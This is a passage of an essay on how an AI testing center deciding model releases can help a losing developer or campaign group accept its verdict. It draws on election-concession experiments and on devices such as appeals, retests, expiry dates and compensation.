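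Scoring evaluators' forecasts against events stops working for rare disasters. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000 per model, and a careful evaluator says so while a careless one says 1 in 100,000. After 100 models, there is a 90% chance that no disaster has happened, in which case the careless evaluator has the slightly better score. The careless evaluator would score worse only after a disaster. It would take about 3,000 models to have a 95% chance of seeing even one, and Gray Swan's tracker covers 78.

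An alternative is to score evaluators on common events, such as broken safeguards, but this may not show whom to trust about rare ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* analyzes predictions about threats to humanity that 169 experts and superforecasters made in 2022. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers, and people's accuracy on those had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that nothing will change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't occur.

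The superforecasters were less worried than the experts about extinction from AI, and were about as accurate over all the questions. Those who worry about AI could still point to one result in their favor. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and the experts had given this an 8.6% chance, compared with the superforecasters' 2.3%. A good record on common events is a sound reason to trust an evaluator's tests and to prefer that evaluator to one with a bad record, but no one can use it to determine whether a developer or a campaigner is right about a catastrophe that neither has seen.

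## Helping the losing side accept a verdict

A good record takes years to build, but a developer whose model fails a test this week, or a campaigner who sees a model cleared, has to decide now whether to accept the verdict. What people on their own side say about the verdict and their chances of a better result next time may both influence them.

### When a losing leader concedes

On election night, a defeated candidate usually tells supporters to accept the result. Peter Esaiasson, Sveinung Arnesen and Hannah Werner tested whether a similar message would help after an ordinary policy decision. *How to be Gracious about Political Loss* (2022) reports three experiments with about 4,700 adults in Sweden and Norway. Participants said whether they wanted their municipality to ban begging, then learned what an imaginary council had decided. (The last experiment also used a proposal to raise road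 tolls for diesel cars.)

Some losers learned only the result. Others also heard that the leader of a party on their side was disappointed and thought the decision was wrong. In the concession version, the leader made the same complaint but added that this is what living in a democracy is like.

The study's online appendix, *How to be civil about political loss* (2020), reports the results for losers in sections S.I. 3, S.I. 6 and S.I. 10, each titled *Effects on losers*. The table shows how each message changed the losers' answers, compared with learning only the result. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

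| | Study 1: Sweden, 481 losers, 7-point scale | Study 2: Norway, 1,279 losers, 5-point scale | Study 3: Norway, 1,394 losers, 5-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness after complaint only | +0.27 | +0.06 | +0.22* |
| Fairness after complaint and concession | +0.88* | +0.35* | +0.30* |
| Acceptance after complaint and concession | +0.13 | +0.29* | +0.16 |

In study 2, losers who learned only the result rated the fairness of the process at 3.74 on average. The scale ran from 1 ("not at all fair") to 5 ("very fair"), with 4 meaning "fair" (*S.I. 5 Pre-treatment, vignette, post-treatment*), so the concession moved the average from just below "fair" to just above it. The Swedish effect looks larger mainly because the Swedish scale was longer; both effects are a little under half a standard deviation. Swedish winners rated the process 1.33 points higher than losers who learned only the result,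 and the concession closed about two-thirds of that gap.

Acceptance of the decision changed less. Only study 2 found a clear effect, and the concession in that study did not measurably increase trust in the politicians who made the decision. The Swedish estimate for acceptance is too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit.

Study 3 casts some doubt on whether conceding is what helps. A complaint alone raised perceived fairness by 0.22, and the concession added only 0.08. Losers may just like to hear someone speak up for them. It also made no difference whether the speaker was a party leader or a local newspaper that had opposed the decision.

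Esaiasson advises leaders to confirm that their side has a point before reminding supporters of the rules, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Good loser messages support democracy*. This advice is sensible, but the experiments did not test it, because every concession began with a complaint. The concessions also came from the leader of a party on the losing side, not necessarily the participant's own party.

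The equivalent after a "do not release" verdict would be a chief executive telling employees that the testing center got it wrong but had the right to decide. On this evidence, the employees would probably think better of the test but might be no more willing to shelve the model. The effect on fairness also seemed somewhat weaker among people who cared most about begging, although the estimates are too rough to be sure. Engineers who had spent two years on a model would probably care more about it than most of those people cared about begging.

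### Officials who vouch for a result

A message is more persuasive when it comes from someone who has checked the result and would have preferred a different one. *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment run before the 2022 US midterms, in which some participants read about Republican judges and officials who had rejected Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Among Republicans, 43.8% of those who read this believed that Biden was the rightful winner, compared with 32.5% of those who read something unrelated. In the experiment by Berlinski and colleagues, news corrections had barely changed Republicans' views.

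The researchers could no longer detect the effect one or two months later, though their estimates were too imprecise to show that it had disappeared. In Brazil, similar statements by allies of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, worked less consistently than a plain description of how officials keep elections secure.

Results also vary with the messenger. Bergeron-Boutin, Clayton and colleagues (2023), in *Communicating with Voters to Build Trust in the U.S. Election System*, describe one experiment in which messages from several Republican politicians raised Republicans' trust, and another in which messages from Arnold Schwarzenegger and Mitch McConnell did not. Both men had criticized Trump, so some Republicans may no longer have seen them as on their side. Woodley and Greene (2024), in *Restoring Electoral Confidence*, found that politicians' statements alone persuaded strong Republicans.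 Moderate Republicans responded consistently only when they also learned what ordinary Republicans believed.

Officials can also reassure people by explaining their own work. Boudreau, Gaudette and colleagues (2026), in *How Research–Practice Partnerships Can Strengthen Experiments Designed to Build Trust*, showed Americans a video of about a minute in which Stephen Richer, the Republican recorder of Maricopa County, described how the county protects its count. Trust in that count rose by about 0.27 on a four-point scale, with little difference between the parties. The video hardly affected trust in elections elsewhere. The survey was run in October 2024, before anybody had lost, so it is better evidence on building trust in advance than on repairing it after a loss.

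If a model fails a test, the most persuasive witness might be a respected engineer at the company that made it. If the model passes, it might be a well-known campaigner. An evaluator can't tell these people what to say, but it can let each side send someone to watch the test, as parties do at a vote count. Neutral observers should attend too. In a 2022 survey cited by Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues, 61% of Americans said nonpartisan observers would increase their confidence in an election, compared with 43% for partisan observers.

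The likely loser could carry out part of the procedure. *An illusion of unfairness in random coin flips* reports 11 studies with 5,925 participants, in which people who lost a coin flip thought it less fair when their opponent had tossed the coin. For example, a developer could draw the random sample of test tasks from a sealed pool while campaigners watch. This wouldn't change the odds, but it would remove one reason to suspect the evaluator.

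### Learning why others wanted the result

Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tried to make losing easier by showing people the experiences behind others' views. They recruited 181 Americans to vote on three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. About half had first spent 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. After voting, about half of all participants explored a display that placed other people along a line from opposition to support, where they could click on a person to read a short biography and hear recordings from that person's interview. Everyone then learned that each vote had gone against them.

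The display raised trust in the process by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how the decision was made by 0.77. Its effect on willingness to comply was smaller, at 0.34, and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. It did not measurably change people's views on the proposals. The interview made participants feel more heard, by 0.51, but had no clear effect on trust.

The two did not add up. Fulay and colleagues estimated a negative interaction, so the display helped much less when people had also given an interview:

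*Effect of the display on trust = 0.71 − 0.53 × Interviewed*

Among participants who had been interviewed, the effect falls to 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that they had invested more and so took the loss harder. In *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014) offer the related explanation that having a say leads people to expect to get what they want. An evaluator that invites comments should therefore tell people beforehand how much their comments can change. However, the interviewed participants had come back after a week, while the others were new recruits, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

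Because everybody lost, the experiment can't show whether the display narrows the gap between winners and losers. Winners might have gained just as much trust from it, leaving the gap unchanged. Also, the comparison group saw little beyond the result and a brief justification, so a simpler explanation might have helped almost as much as the recordings did.

Citizens' assemblies provide the conversation that the display lacked. Randomly chosen people hear from experts and talk for several weekends before they make recommendations. Fulay and colleagues note that assemblies often have room for only 100 to 200 people and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Evaluators mainly need to find out whether assemblies reassure the millions who don't take part.

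The best-known cases give mixed evidence. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended liberalizing the abortion law, and two-thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. Opponents conceded, but they might have done so after such a clear vote even without an assembly. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised 150 citizens he would pass on their climate proposals "without filter". He later rejected or weakened many of the proposals, and the citizens gave his government poor marks. They had been heard at length and then lost, much like the interviewed participants in the American experiment.

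An assembly could help decide how much added risk the public should tolerate in return for a useful medical system, which is a question of values. The evaluator could then point to a limit it had not set. The assembly would be a poor judge of whether a particular model can help someone make a pathogen.

### Losing repeatedly

People may find a hearing less convincing each time they lose. Marien, Kern and Muradova point out in *The Effect of Repeated Losses on Legitimacy Perceptions* that researchers have rarely tested this directly, though elections offer some clues. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues found that Democrats were far more distrustful than Republicans before the 2018 midterms, two years after losing the presidency, and that the gap disappeared after Democrats won back the House. But Republicans' distrust of the national count persisted after they regained the House in 2022. A later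 win can restore trust, but it may not be enough when leaders keep calling the earlier defeat a fraud.

A rare loss by the side expected to win can reassure even that side's supporters. When Zambia's ruling party lost the 2021 election despite its strong influence over the electoral commission, trust in elections rose among supporters of both sides. Similarly, a single well-founded decision by an AI oversight institution to block a system could give campaigners hope.

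An unexpected loss damages trust more than an expected one. *Suspicious Minds* found that Americans who had not expected their candidate to lose in 2020 lowered their rating of the election's integrity more than those who had expected it. An evaluator can reduce the shock by sharing early results with both the developer and campaigners, though this gives them more time to lobby. Sharing the results only with the developer would be quicker but would give campaigners a new complaint.

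For a developer, the hope of passing a later test also has a financial value:

*Value of cooperating = chance of passing a retest × revenue still available by then*

*Value of fighting = chance of overturning the verdict × revenue still available by then − cost of the fight*

Suppose a developer has a 60% chance of passing a retest. If the retest comes in two months, when the model could still earn $300 million, cooperating is worth $180 million. A lawsuit costs $10 million, takes six months, and has a 25% chance of success. The model could still earn $160 million by then, so suing is worth $30 million. If the retest takes a year and only $40 million is left by then, cooperating is worth $24 million, so the developer does better by suing. These invented figures show why a slow retest can give a company almost as much reason to sue as no retest at all.

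### What a second chance could look like

Suppose a national testing center decides whether AI models can be released, and it is examining one from a developer called Alder. Watchline, a campaign group, wants the center to block the model. The center could offer whichever side loses several kinds of second chance.

| Device | If the center blocks the model | If the center clears the model |
|---|---|---|
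| Appeal | Alder has 14 days to ask a panel that had no part in the test to review it | Watchline has the same right |
| Retest | Alder documents a fix and gets a new test within 60 days | Watchline gets a new test if it presents new evidence of danger |
| Conditional release | Alder can supply hospitals and other customers the center has checked | Alder must withdraw the model if certain incidents occur, which the center lists in advance |
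| Expiry date | The block ends after a year unless the center renews it | The clearance ends after a year unless the model passes an updated test |
| Compensation | A public fund pays Alder's costs if the panel finds that the center broke its own rules | The fund pays for Watchline's experts if the panel finds the same |

**Appeals** can change who benefits from mistakes. Suppose the center and the panel are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, and the loser always appeals if it can. If only Alder may appeal, a dangerous model gets through when the center wrongly clears it, or when the center blocks it and the panel wrongly reverses the block:

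*0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.19*

A harmless model stays blocked only if both bodies make a mistake, which happens 1% of the time. But one-sided appeals would nearly double the share of dangerous models that reach the market, from 10% to 19%. If Watchline can appeal too, the panel makes the final decision in every case and both error rates return to 10%. The appeal improves accuracy only if the panel is more accurate than the center, so the panel needs more time or expertise.

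**Retesting** under loose rules favors developers who keep trying. A dangerous model with a 10% chance of passing each test by luck has a 41% chance of passing at least one of five. The center should require a real change to the model or its safeguards before each retest, use new tasks each time and publish the number of attempts. The June 2026 dispute over Fable ended in something like a retest, but no published rule specified in advance what kind of fix from Anthropic would be enough.

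**Conditional release** gives each side part of what it wanted, as the Swedish compromise over school closures did. In Alder's case, the hospitals get the model and the company earns some revenue, while Watchline gets a release limited to fewer users and a list of incidents that would end it. The list matters most to Watchline because it specifies what evidence would change the verdict. But if nobody enforced the conditions, Watchline would soon be more suspicious than if the model had been cleared without any.

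**Expiry dates** help campaigners who would otherwise face a long series of permanent defeats. They also force the center to review old blocks, which matters because no accident can reveal that a block was a mistake. The rule should specify what happens if the center misses the deadline, since whoever benefits from a delay will try to cause one. Expiry and withdrawal do not work for a model that anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

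**Compensation** is the riskiest of these devices. In 1993, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site in their community. About half said yes, but only about a quarter did when the offer included money. The money may have made accepting the site seem like taking a bribe instead of doing a civic duty. Investors in Alder would object less to being paid, but Watchline's members might react as the Swiss did if the center cleared the model and then offered their group money. Paying for every blocked model would also protect developers from the cost of building dangerous ones. The table therefore limits compensation to cases in which the center broke its own rules.

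### Why a leader would concede

Leaders often have good reasons to keep disputing a loss. Richer, who had spent years defending Maricopa County's elections, lost the Republican primary for his own job in July 2024. Other candidates seem to follow prominent leaders in deciding whether to concede. According to Bright Line Watch's *Concessions and non-concessions in the 2020 and 2022 elections for Congress*, 45% of defeated Republican candidates publicly conceded in 2020, when Trump refused to, and 59% did in 2022.

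Concessions may also have benefits that opinion polls don't measure. *Presidential Election Concessions*, which covers elections worldwide from 1980 to 2024, found fewer protests after elections in which the loser conceded. This doesn't prove that conceding prevented protests, since candidates may concede more readily when the result is clear and their supporters are calm.

Alder's chief executive would worry about investors and lawsuits. If she said the test was fair, a customer who had used an earlier version could quote her in court. Many US states keep a doctor's expression of regret out of malpractice trials, and a similar rule could let her accept the center's procedure without admitting liability. She would have another reason to concede if she expected the center to test her next model and her rivals' models by the same rules. Attacking the center now would make its future "safe"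 verdicts less useful to Alder's salespeople.

Watchline's director has members and donors who may see any concession as a betrayal. She can defend a concession more easily if she helped design the test and if the verdict includes something she asked for, such as the list of incidents. Conceding is also easier because she doesn't have to agree with the verdict. In the Scandinavian experiments, the leader still called the decision wrong.

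### Could these methods win trust for a bad evaluator?

A method that makes the losing side more trusting could also help an evaluator that doesn't deserve trust. MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, warned that authorities can use fair-looking procedures to manipulate and exploit people, because people care so much about being heard and treated with respect. For example, a captured evaluator could hold sympathetic hearings and still clear every model.

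Fulay and colleagues fixed every result in their experiment in advance and chose which people appeared in the display so that average support matched the result. Participants who saw the display still trusted the process more. This was a legitimate way to study people on the losing side, but a dishonest evaluator could use the same technique to make an unpopular verdict look popular.

One reply is that procedures have too little effect to manipulate many people, as the 27 Swedish experiments suggest. This is only partly reassuring, because a captured evaluator may only need critics to think the process was fair and stop asking questions, even if they don't accept its verdicts.

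A better reply is that losers can also trust a good evaluator too little, and correcting that mistake is not manipulation. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures and in later talks that we should aim for trust in trustworthy people and institutions, rather than for more trust as such. On her view, an evaluator should give people evidence they can use to judge it. It can do so partly by making itself vulnerable, as a shop does when it promises to take back a pair of socks without asking questions.

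O'Neill's argument supports some of these devices more than others. A right of appeal makes the center vulnerable because a panel may expose its mistakes. Expiry dates also make it vulnerable if the updated test could contradict the old one. A sympathetic hearing or a moving set of recordings carries no such risk, so a bad evaluator could offer either as easily as a good one.

A concession can be evidence too, but only if the leader was free to withhold it. Suppose people think there is a 0.7 probability that the test was sound. Alder's chief scientist watched it, and she would concede 60% of the time after a sound test and 10% of the time after a flawed one. If she concedes, Bayes' rule gives:

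*P(sound after concession) = (0.7 × 0.6) ÷ (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.93*

If Alder's contract with the center requires her to praise the test, she will do so whether or not it was sound, so the probability should stay at 0.7. The center should therefore never make a quick retest, compensation or future access depend on a concession. It should also publish any payments to people who vouch for its work.

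An appeal panel could become a formality. If it never overturns a verdict, the center may be very accurate or the panel may be approving everything. To find out which, an outside body could send the panel a few test reports that contain deliberate errors and publish how many the panel catches.
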